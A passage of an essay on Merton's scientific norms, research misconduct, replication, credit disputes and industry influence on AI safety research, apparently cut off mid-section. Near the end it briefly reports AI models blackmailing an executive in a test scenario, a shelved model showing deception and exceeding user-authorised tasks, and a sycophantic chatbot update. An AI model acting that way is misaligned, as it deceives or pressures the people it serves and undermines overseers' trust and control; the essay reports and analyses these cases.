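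Its comparisons between groups are more informative, because everyone answered the same questions. Scientists who described their fields as competitive reported more counter-normative behaviour, and academics reported following the norms more than researchers at for-profit companies. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* points out that the survey's respondents in physics, mathematics and engineering, the fields nearest to AI, showed very high adherence to communalism. Focus groups with 51 scientists, reported in *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists’ Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007), blamed competition for strategic game-playing and a decline in open sharing.

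Researchers also support the norms less when asked about particular practices rather than general ideals. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* asked about practices and found only small majorities in line with communalism, universalism and organised scepticism. On disinterestedness, a small majority said that researchers should change their interests to get funding. An earlier survey of British academics likewise found disinterestedness the least popular norm. Changing interests to get funding need not violate the norm, since Merton's disinterestedness concerns how honestly people report their results, not why they chose the subject.

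### How common misconduct is

Surveys usually separate misconduct, such as faking data, from "questionable research practices". These include dropping data points after checking whether removing them makes a result significant, claiming to have predicted a chance finding, and citing papers without reading them. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* cites the best-known American figures, which Martinson, Anderson and De Vries published in 2005. A third of their respondents admitted to at least one of ten dubious behaviours in the previous three years, but under 2 per cent admitted to misconduct.

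People who falsify data have a reason to lie about it in surveys. Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) surveyed academics in the Netherlands using a method in which chance sometimes dictates the answer, so a "yes" does not prove that the respondent committed misconduct. From 6,813 replies, they estimated that about 8 per cent had fabricated or falsified data at least once in three years. About half said they often engaged in at least one questionable practice. Only about a fifth of those invited took part, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Even the lower American figure is hard to reconcile with Merton's belief that fraud was almost absent from science.

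Scientists again report wrongdoing by colleagues more often than they admit their own. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* cites a meta-analysis by Daniele Fanelli in which over 14 per cent of scientists said they had witnessed serious misconduct by others, and up to 72 per cent said they had seen questionable practices. These numbers don't measure how many people cheat, since a whole department may witness the same fraud.

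Scientists seem to excuse much of what they admit to, and a norm does little to restrain conduct that people see as ordinary sloppiness. In *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, Entradas, Feng and Carneiro e Sousa (2026) surveyed 1,573 researchers at Portuguese universities and found that respondents admitted to practices they did not consider serious.

Belief in the norms may still make some difference. Brooker (2026), in *Why researchers cut corners*, asked 3,050 researchers, mostly in Europe and the United States, about questionable practices, their values and the pressures on them. Researchers more committed to organised scepticism and universalism admitted to fewer such practices, while those under more pressure to publish admitted to more. These three links were small and similar in strength (coefficients of -0.15 and -0.14 for the two norms, and 0.12 for publication pressure).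 Commitment to communalism was barely related to conduct. Pressure to win funding showed no clear link, which fits poorly with the view that money is the main cause of questionable research.

Brooker's respondents were volunteers, and the survey can't establish causation. People who say they hold high standards may also be less willing to admit falling short of them. But the results suggest that neither good values nor good incentives would be enough alone.

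### What happened when other teams repeated the work

Replication projects rely less on what scientists say about themselves. The largest to date is SCORE, which involved 865 researchers and was funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It drew its sample from 3,900 papers in the social and behavioural sciences published between 2009 and 2018. As part of SCORE, Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). They found that 49 per cent of the papers replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The typical effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

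A replication rate of one half is less damning than it sounds. Tyner and colleagues got rates from 29 to 75 per cent, depending on which of thirteen criteria of success they applied. They had chosen only positive results, some of which would have been lucky, so they expected some decline even if every author had behaved perfectly. A study can fail to replicate because the original team cheated, because it had bad luck, or because the second team changed something that mattered.

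Figures on sharing are more direct evidence about the norms. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises another part of SCORE, in which researchers looked for the data behind 600 papers and found it for only 24 per cent. Other analysts could reproduce the published numbers at least approximately in 91 per cent of cases where both data and code had been shared, compared with 38 per cent where they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

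Cancer biologists were no more open. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team tried, from 2013 to 2020, to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described an experiment fully enough for another laboratory to repeat it without asking questions. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of experiments, and for 32 per cent they were no help at all or never replied. The team asked for the underlying data wherever it was not public, and got nothing for 68 per cent of experiments. They completed 50 of the 193. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the positive effects in those 50 were typically 85 per cent smaller than in the original papers.

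A Brazilian project avoided the problem of uncooperative authors by leaving the gaps in its protocols for the 56 participating laboratories to fill in. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, between 15 and 45 per cent of experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. The coordinators then found errors in how they had compiled the data, and corrected 26 of the 143 replications. This is organised scepticism as Merton meant it, though applying it to fairly ordinary experiments took an unusually large and well-organised team.

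Scientists are better at recognising weak findings than the published record suggests. When people in the SCORE project predicted which claims would replicate, the best methods of combining their forecasts were right 76 to 78 per cent of the time. Many researchers evidently had a fair idea of which results were shaky, but had seldom tested them and published the answer. They had little reason to, since journals and universities reward new findings far more than checks on old ones.

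Researchers are more open when someone requires it. SCORE found data more often in economics and political science than in other social sciences, and papers in those two fields were also easier to reproduce. According to the Center for Open Science, journals across the social sciences have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code, and some now check the results before publication. Researchers in 2009 to 2018 presumably believed in sharing as much as researchers do now, but an author who refuses to share may now lose the publication.

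### Are the norms only rhetoric?

The British sociologist Michael Mulkay argued from this kind of evidence in *Norms and Ideology in Science* (1976) that Merton's norms do not govern scientists at all. If they did, the community would reward people for following them. But scientists earn rewards by producing results that colleagues find useful, and those colleagues rarely know or ask how generously the author shared data.

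Mulkay also thought that scientists choose their principles to suit the occasion. He had studied radio astronomers and used them as an example. A Cambridge group detected the first pulsars in 1967 and kept quiet about them until its paper came out in February 1968. Critics called this secrecy. Defenders replied that a team may check a strange result, and start following it up, before it tells its competitors. Each side could quote a respectable rule, so in Mulkay's view the rules could not have decided anybody's conduct. He regarded them as a vocabulary that scientists used to justify themselves, and that their leaders also used to persuade politicians to give science money and independence.

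He was right about the politicians, as scientists' defence of refereeing before Congress in 1975 showed. He was probably right about small breaches too, as the Portuguese survey suggests.

But people can use a rule to justify themselves only if their audience accepts it. Harriet Zuckerman, Merton's colleague, answered such critics by describing norms as standards for judging behaviour rather than predictions of it. Drivers break speed limits every day, but police still use the limits to decide whom to fine. The Cambridge astronomers needed an excuse for staying silent for six months, while a firm with a new alloy would not have needed one.

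We now have better evidence on rewards than Mulkay had. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared the earlier papers of scientists who retracted an article with closely matched papers by others. Citations to the earlier work fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year, but the loss disappeared when the scientists had reported the error themselves. Colleagues withdrew trust from scientists who had left others to find their errors, rather than from everyone who had made one.

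These sanctions depend on someone noticing the misconduct. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for years, even though the community's standards were clear. As Christensen and colleagues recount, he compared his position to having a jar of cookies on his desk with nobody watching. After junior colleagues reported him in 2011, his university dismissed him and journals retracted more than fifty of his papers.

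### Credit as the pay of science

In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), Merton described "an elaborate system for allocating rewards" (quoted by Schintler and colleagues), most of them forms of recognition. Scientists cite one another, give one another prizes and name laws and comets after their discoverers. Those who are recognized in these ways then tend to get posts and grants.

Merton noticed that even modest people fought over priority, and that colleagues with nothing to gain often fought on their behalf. He took this as a sign that a shared rule was at stake, and not just vanity. When Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay on natural selection in 1858, Darwin was appalled both at losing the credit for twenty years' work and at the thought of seeming to grab it. His friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker settled the matter by having both men's papers read at the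 same meeting. Merton also warned that a community that prizes originality so highly gives its members a motive to steal or fake it.

Partha Dasgupta and Paul David developed the idea in economic terms in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). Research funders face two problems. They cannot easily tell whether a scientist is working hard or well, and a finding is most useful to society if it is free to everyone, which leaves the scientist with nothing to sell. Rewarding the first person to publish addresses both. The funder pays for results instead of effort, and the scientist has to give the finding away to get the reward. A scientist who narrowly misses being first may get nothing for years of work, so universities reduce the risk by paying a salary for teaching.

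Dasgupta and David thought that academic and commercial research differ in the incentives to disclose results, rather than in their methods or the sort of person who does them. The same chemist may run the same experiment in a university, where she gains by disclosing the result, or in a company, where her employer usually gains by controlling it. On this account, a scientist's conduct can change when she moves to industry even if her values stay the same.

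Credit for priority, however, gives a scientist a strong reason to publish a finished discovery but a much weaker reason to publish the steps towards it, which may help a rival finish first. The philosopher Michael Strevens, in *Scientific Sharing* (2017), argued that scientists would all do better if everyone shared early, and would sign a contract to do so, but that each would then be tempted to break it. On his account, communalism is that contract, and the community has to enforce it. Remco Heesen, also a philosopher, replied in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017) that enforcement is often unnecessary. If each step is publishable and earns some credit, a scientist who cares only about credit may share it at once, because a rival could claim that step first while she waits.

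### A worked example

Suppose that a problem has two stages, each worth 1 unit of credit, and that a scientist has just solved the first. If she publishes, she collects 1 unit immediately. Her rivals then know what she knows, so she has an even chance of winning the second stage. On average she gets

1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

If she hides the first stage and works on alone, her head start gives her a 0.7 chance of finishing both stages before anyone else. Otherwise a rival gets there first and she earns nothing. On average she gets

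0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

She should publish, even if she doesn't care about the norms. This is Heesen's case. If a slightly bigger head start raised her chance of success to 0.8, hiding would yield 1.6, and only her conscience or fear of disapproval would make her share, as in Strevens's case.

There may also be a commercial prize, V, for whoever finishes the second stage first, such as a patent or a product that reaches the market before its competitors. Publishing gives her a 0.5 chance of the prize and hiding gives her a 0.7 chance, so the averages become 1.5 + 0.5V and 1.4 + 0.7V. Hiding has the higher average when 0.2V is greater than 0.1, which means when V exceeds 0.5.

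| Commercial prize (V) | Publish | Hide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.80 |
| 10 | 6.50 | 8.40 |

So a prize worth half as much as one stage's credit is enough to end voluntary sharing. These numbers are invented, but whenever secrecy improves the odds of finishing first, a large enough prize will outweigh the credit that secrecy puts at risk.

Disapproval could make sharing the better choice again if it were strong enough. In the example, when V is 2, colleagues would have to impose a penalty of more than 0.3 units on anyone who hides a result, which a few cold receptions and lost invitations might achieve. When V is 10, the penalty would have to exceed 1.9 units, which is nearly all the scientific credit available for the whole problem. Loss of esteem alone cannot be that large a penalty, but a journal, funder or regulator that controls something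 the company needs might be able to impose one.

The model leaves out several reasons to publish. A young scientist who needs a job next year may prefer a certain 1 unit to a gamble that leaves her with nothing three times in ten. Patents let an inventor disclose some findings and still profit from them. A company may also publish to attract researchers who want to build a reputation. The model also assumes that the scientist can choose, but in a company the employer usually decides what to release, and the employer collects V.

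### Two disputes over credit in 2026

In the example, publishing beats hiding because the first stage keeps earning its full unit of credit. If the person who finishes the second stage gets most of the glory, and the scientist who published the first receives less than 0.9, then publishing is worth less than 1.4 to her and she would do better to hide her work, even with no commercial prize. Scientists' willingness to share therefore depends a good deal on whether later researchers acknowledge the work they built on. In the autumn of 2026, scientists accused two AI companies, in different ways, of taking credit that belonged at least partly to others.

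On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-produced, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and the proof settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross et al. (November 2026) also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

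The committee acted as Merton would have wanted. Its members judged the proof on its merits, regardless of who or what had written it, and treated the missing credit as a separate fault. A proof checker could not have found that fault, because it checks only whether each step follows from the last, not whose idea it was.

The complaint is about more than courtesy, because mathematicians' posts and grants depend on other people knowing what they contributed. They built up the earlier results over many years and published them, as the norm requires, so that others could complete the work. OpenAI's revenue hardly depends on whether mathematicians think it cites generously. The community can tell the company that it has broken the rule, but the penalty it would impose on a member, a poorer reputation among the people who decide on jobs and prizes, does OpenAI little harm. It may do more harm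 to individual researchers at OpenAI who hope to be taken seriously as mathematicians.

The second dispute is harder to judge, because the parties disagree about what happened. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running on its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. As of early October nobody knew what the new system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026).

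He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026).

Independent discovery is a plausible explanation. Many pairs of scientists have reached the same result separately, most famously Darwin and Wallace, and anyone can search a public DNA database. If so, the ordinary rule gives priority to whoever went public first, even though that is hard on the Copenhagen team. If people steered the agents towards the find, Anthropic gave Claude credit that belonged to those people. Anthropic's records of the search could probably show how much guidance the agents had, and the company could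 let an outside biologist examine them. A Copenhagen scientist who suspected another university of the same thing could ask to see the laboratory notebooks, and the university would have rules for investigating the complaint.

The dispute also shows the risk that once led scientists to hide their discoveries in anagrams. In the worked example, a scientist who lets a rival learn her first stage, with no public record that it was hers, has an even chance of winning both units. She can therefore expect 1 unit, compared with 1.4 if she had kept the result secret and 1.5 if she had published it. If Anthropic's account of its safeguards is right, a scientist who types an unpublished result into Claude does not take this risk. But she can't check the safeguards herself, and the company that runs the model now also competes with her for discoveries. Posting a dated preprint before she asks the model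 for help would protect her claim.

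## Can researchers paid by AI companies be disinterested?

Researchers paid by AI companies can be disinterested in Merton's sense, because he asked only that institutions hold scientists to the truth of their claims, whatever the scientists stand to gain. Drug company chemists hope their drugs will work, and many of their results are still sound. But a sponsor's money can bias results toward what the sponsor wants, and it can also bias the choice of questions, so that nobody runs studies the sponsor would dislike. Journals and regulators have learned to catch much of the bias in results but have done much less about the choice of questions, which is probably the bigger problem in AI.

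### Scientists in company laboratories

The sociologist William Kornhauser's *Scientists in Industry* (1962) is the classic account of why scientists and companies might clash. In his view, science as a profession values contributions to knowledge, high quality and long programmes of work, while companies want profit, low costs and quick results. Universities also teach scientists to communicate openly, so those who join a company object to its secrecy on principle and get less recognition because of it. Kornhauser expected the most academically minded scientists to suffer most.

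Later researchers had trouble finding this conflict. Merrick (1975), in *Young Scientists and Their Work*, surveyed 357 British doctoral students in physics and chemistry, and interviewed 40 of them again after about a year in industry. Those in industry took commercial aims for granted and were eager to be useful. The students who went on to academic careers had been no more devoted to pure science than those who left. Merrick also describes a study by Barry Barnes, who interviewed science undergraduates and later spoke to 55 of them in their industrial jobs. Hardly any cared much about publishing, including those who had stressed its importance at university, and their attitudes closely matched their employers' policies.

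Though these results are reassuring about scientists' happiness, they are rather worrying about their norms. If people adopt whatever publication policy their employer has, we shouldn't expect a doctorate to keep a researcher open about her work after she joins an AI company.

The historian Steven Shapin defended company laboratories in *The Scientific Life* (2008). He argued that nobody can know in advance which research will prove useful, so a company that supervises its scientists too closely will stifle the work it is paying for. Kenneth Mees, who ran Eastman Kodak's laboratories from 1912 to 1955, held that "the best way to plan science is not to". Many university scientists spent their days teaching and applying for grants. Shapin saw no essential difference between universities and industry in the scope they offered for inquiry.

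Smith (2009), in *It's like getting married*, objected that Shapin relied heavily on people who managed company laboratories or earned their living in them, and that these people's view had no more authority than the sociologists'. The Nation's *Lab Test* criticized him for showing only that scientists could be happy in companies. The public needs to know whether the profit motive distorts the questions company scientists study and the quality of their results. That seems right to ask. Mees could leave a chemist alone for months because Kodak would own whatever the chemist found.

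However, survey evidence mostly supports Shapin on everyday freedom. In *Twins or Strangers?*, Sauermann and Stephan (2010) analysed a survey of more than 5,000 life and physical scientists in the United States. Over half of those in industry were very satisfied with their independence, and 60 per cent had published in the previous five years.

Scientists also seem willing to accept lower pay for permission to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) asked biologists looking for permanent research jobs about their offers. The 66 with more than one research offer had 166 between them. Able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two, so Stern compared offers made to the same person. Employers that allowed publication offered salaries about 25 per cent lower, and the gap remained when he left out university jobs.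 But over 90 per cent of the offers allowed publication, so the estimate depends on the dozen or so offers that did not.

Scientists also vary widely around that average. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists how much extra pay they would want to take a job that barred them from publishing. Some cared a great deal about publishing, and others regarded it as a burden. The more able scientists tended to want more pay. A company that prefers secrecy can therefore fill its posts with people who don't mind it, but it will struggle to hire the best. Stern's biologists could choose between openness and money, but an AI researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has only a handful of possible employers, all of which keep important work secret.

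### Ziman's account of commissioned science

The British physicist John Ziman thought that industrial science followed different rules. In *Real Science* (2000) he summed them up with the acronym PLACE, for proprietary, local, authoritarian, commissioned and expert. Metapsychology's review of the book explains the terms. The results are proprietary, so the scientists need not share them. The problems are local and technical, and solving them may add little to general understanding. Managers have the authority, commission work to solve specific problems, and value scientists more as experts than as sources of new ideas.

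Much of the safety work at a frontier lab fits this description. A team tests a particular model before its release, and the company owns the results. The description fits less well when a lab lets researchers work on general problems, such as interpreting what happens inside a model, and publish what they learn.

Ziman worried mainly that universities were changing in the same way. In a passage that *Post-Academic Science* (2009) quotes, he described research groups turning into "small business enterprises" for which winning the next grant or contract becomes an end in itself. He called the result post-academic science and, in a 1995 lecture reported by Times Higher Education, warned that it could make science less objective. In *Ciencia y sociedad civil*, he argued that a democracy needs some scientists who are independent of companies and politicians to correct the biases of everyone else's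 research.

On this view, company researchers can be as partisan as they like, as long as enough competent people outside the companies can contradict them. The moon scientists' stubbornness didn't do much harm because their rivals could study the same rocks. Partisan researchers at AI companies have fewer rivals, because so many of the people who could contradict them work for the same few firms.

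### How sponsors shifted results in tobacco and drug research

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured the effect of tobacco money on 106 reviews of the evidence. They found that 94 per cent of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the other reviews.

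Drug companies could mislead doctors by choosing which results to publish, even if every published number was accurate. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials in the files of the US drug regulator with what had appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or doubtful, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, while the regulator considered only 51 per cent positive.

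A sponsor can also get favourable results by choosing whom to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how drug companies supported heart researchers whose methods tended to make a class of drugs for irregular heartbeat look safe and effective. The money often helped these researchers rise to the top of their field. In 1989, a publicly funded trial found that more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo. The researchers may all have been honest, since the companies only had to fund people who already believed in the drugs.

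### What registration and disclosure repaired

Drug research improved once outsiders made sponsors register their trials before knowing the results. Leading medical journals began requiring this in 2005, and a 2007 US law required sponsors to register most drug trials and post the results. A failed trial now leaves a public record even if nobody publishes a paper about it.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, examines large heart trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. New treatments may also have become harder to find, but a drop that steep suggests that many of the earlier researchers had been choosing which outcome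 to emphasise after seeing the data. Since these trials were publicly funded, academics evidently needed the registration rule too, not only researchers paid by companies.

Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41 per cent of the clinical trials covered by the US reporting law. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, probably because they employ people to meet regulators' deadlines. A firm with a strong interest in the outcome can follow a clear rule better than a university does, if someone writes the rule and checks compliance.

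Disclosing funding is a weaker remedy, because it warns readers about the bias without removing it. Readers also tend to apply the warning to good and bad studies alike. In an experiment that Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published in 2012, doctors read summaries of invented drug trials and trusted the company-funded ones less, even when the trial was rigorous. In technology research the warning is often missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people whom Meta says it has supported through grants and fellowships, but found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. The two numbers do not give a rate of non-disclosure, because one is a count of people and the other of papers. They also found papers whose authors named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests.

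AI companies have no general duty to register a safety test before running it. When a company publishes a reassuring result, an outsider usually can't tell whether it came from the first version of the test or the tenth.

Registration might not be enough anyway. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a study of the 2020 US election by Meta and academics. The team had registered its plans in advance, but Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the study was under way, and readers learned of them only after publication. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting a factory with air filters only while someone measures its pollution.

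Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found a double standard in the statistics. An internal Meta study of Facebook's benefits for well-being had used a lenient significance threshold of 10 per cent. The election study found that people who stopped using Facebook cast 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump. The raw result was significant at 1.5 per cent, but the team corrected for the number of tests it had run, which raised the figure to 7.6 per cent, and reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, but by the well-being study's threshold the result would still have counted as a significant effect of Facebook on voting. Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose such examples to make a case and don't estimate how common the problem is.

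### What company co-authors change

AI academics who keep their university posts may still take on company habits when they work with company researchers. Houssard tested this on about 9,250 papers with public code, from four areas of AI including computer vision and language processing. Academics alone wrote about 80 per cent of them, company researchers alone wrote 5 per cent, and mixed teams wrote the rest. Houssard compared the three groups' range of topics, routes to publication, code and the attention their papers received.

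Papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics and combined them in more conventional ways. Mixed teams resembled all-company teams in this. Papers with a company author were also less likely to be formally published. About 23 per cent of academic papers went from preprint to full publication, compared with 14 per cent of mixed papers and 5 per cent of company papers. The data probably missed many conference papers, since all three figures are so low, but it is hard to see why that would affect only papers with company authors.

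Academics also benefit in return. Mixed teams did best in both citations and the popularity of their code, while purely academic teams beat company teams only on citations. Houssard calls the result "asymmetrical convergence", a term earlier sociologists used for academic and company habits becoming more alike, mostly to the companies' benefit.

The comparison cannot show that company authors caused the change, because a company may choose academic partners who already work on the topics it likes, as the drug companies did with heart researchers. Either way, the research that gets the most attention is less varied. But Houssard's evidence is about topics and habits, and it gives no reason to think that the mixed teams' results were less accurate.

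### Shares in the company

Most industrial scientists in Kornhauser's day drew a salary, which a single bad result would hardly affect. Frontier labs pay researchers much of their compensation in shares, or in rights to shares that they earn by staying for several years. In October 2025 OpenAI let current and former staff sell $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic was heading for a stock-market listing in November 2026, when The Next Web published *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A listing lets staff sell their shares easily once any initial ban on sales expires.

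Suppose a researcher holds shares worth $2 million and finds a serious fault in a model. If the company discloses the fault now, the share price falls by 2 per cent and she loses $40,000. If the company stays silent and someone else exposes the fault later, the price falls by 10 per cent and she loses $200,000. Her expected loss from silence is $200,000 multiplied by the chance of exposure while she still holds the shares, so silence is cheaper for her if that chance is below 20 per cent.

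The numbers are invented, but they show when shares encourage honesty. She does better to speak up if outsiders can examine the model, because exposure is then likely, and to keep quiet if they can't or if she can sell before they find the fault. A stock market listing makes selling easier, but it also brings regular disclosure duties and the threat of lawsuits from shareholders the company has misled.

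Few researchers would make this calculation consciously, and one finding will seldom move the share price of so large a company. The greater danger is that everyone who could overrule a worried researcher also holds shares and could lose money if a release is delayed. If a lab copied Apollo Research's rule against evaluators with a financial interest, it might have no safety staff left to test its models. But it could pay the people who approve releases in cash rather than shares, or make them keep their shares for several years after each release, so that hidden faults have time to emerge.

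### What labs keep back

Google DeepMind was once among the most open of the large labs. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, that it had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" research about generative AI. One researcher said the company would no longer release anything like the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Others said it was reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

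The publication record is consistent with this report. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, 2025) found signs of a general fall in published generative AI research between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the drop is due partly to competition and partly to the lab's move from pure research to building Gemini.

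Holding back a training method for six months protects a trade secret and does little harm to anyone's understanding of risk. Holding back an unflattering comparison is worse, because it biases the results that outsiders see, much as the missing antidepressant trials did. WIRED reported in December 2025 that, according to its sources, OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for that reason. OpenAI disputed this. Labs can also influence what outside evaluators publish, and some have used non-disparagement agreements with former staff.

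Safety research may suffer less from commercial secrecy than other work. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind from their titles. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that Finke had missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research. One also remarked that labs rarely publish anything that would help competitors improve their best models, but that many still publish useful safety work. If so, the share of a lab's publications that are about safety is a poor guide to how much of its effort goes into safety. The remark is also mildly encouraging, because outsiders most need safety findings.

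### When labs act against their interest

Some of the most important safety research can happen only inside an AI lab or with its help. A lab's staff can study a model before release and examine its training data, internal workings and records of how people use it. Labs also fund work elsewhere. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for alignment research. A rule barring company-funded researchers from safety research would exclude many of the people who know most about the models.

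Labs do publish embarrassing findings. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company and gave them a motive to misbehave. In one test its own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 per cent of runs. Publishing that figure gave competitors, journalists and legislators evidence to use against Anthropic, although a cynic could reply that frightening results also advertise how powerful a model is and how responsible its maker is.

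OpenAI made a more expensive decision in 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks that users authorised.

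The delay presumably cost OpenAI revenue and gave its competitors time. The delay is good evidence that people on a company's payroll can produce unwelcome results and that their managers will sometimes act on them. We can't infer from it how often managers overrule such results, because a release that went ahead despite internal objections may look like any other. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions.

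It is harder for company researchers to stay disinterested about a fault that customers like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, because its other tests looked good and the users who had tried it seemed to like it. The company withdrew the update within days, and its staff published an honest explanation of the mistake, but before the release it had given more weight to users' approval than to the testers' doubts.

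### Which questions companies leave alone

Honest researchers can still leave the public badly informed if a sponsor chooses their subjects. Tobacco companies drew attention away from cigarettes by promoting research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so a referee could have checked every figure in that research and found nothing wrong. Coca-Cola has similarly funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity.

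Strauss and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind in AI. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on bias and ethics came almost entirely from the universities.

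They also searched all the papers' titles and abstracts for words connected with eight risks and settings that matter once people are using a model. The table gives their counts, with credit for each paper split among its authors' institutions. The rates are based on their totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
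|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed models. Their counts support this best for medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies and universities hardly differ on persuasion and flattery, and neither published much about them. Relative to their output, companies wrote about hallucinations twice as often as universities, which makes commercial sense because a model that invents facts loses customers. The smallest counts could easily be due to chance, and the search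 left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests.

Money may not be the only reason for the pattern. Strauss and colleagues also blame a belief, common among the founders of these labs, that the worst danger is a future system that escapes human control. A researcher who believes this will study alignment whoever pays her. She would be disinterested by Merton's definition, even though her employer might have refused to fund a study of whether its chatbot makes lonely teenagers more dependent on it. Strauss and colleagues found no company paper on addiction or on relationships between users and chatbots.

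University researchers can't easily fill such gaps, because the companies hold the records of what users ask and how models respond. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of these records with private details protected, giving accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and letting regulators demand any records they need. Companies would get some legal protection in return, since their records could otherwise become evidence in lawsuits against them.

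Whether the academics could be disinterested would depend largely on who approved them. In the 2020 election study, Meta had to approve every experiment, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, regulators, rather than the largest online platforms, vet researchers who want data on the risks those platforms pose, and can order a platform to provide it. A similar rule for AI companies would let outside researchers study questions that no company had wanted to ask.

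## Who checks a safety claim when results come fast and models are private?

The company that makes a safety claim usually does most of the checking. Its staff design the tests, run them and write the system card, and outsiders examine the work only if the company invites them. Outsiders' limited access to a frontier lab's evidence may matter more than the fact that few such claims reach a journal. Referees often miss errors, and physicists, who can examine one another's evidence, have long relied on preprints.

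### One claim, from experiment to system card

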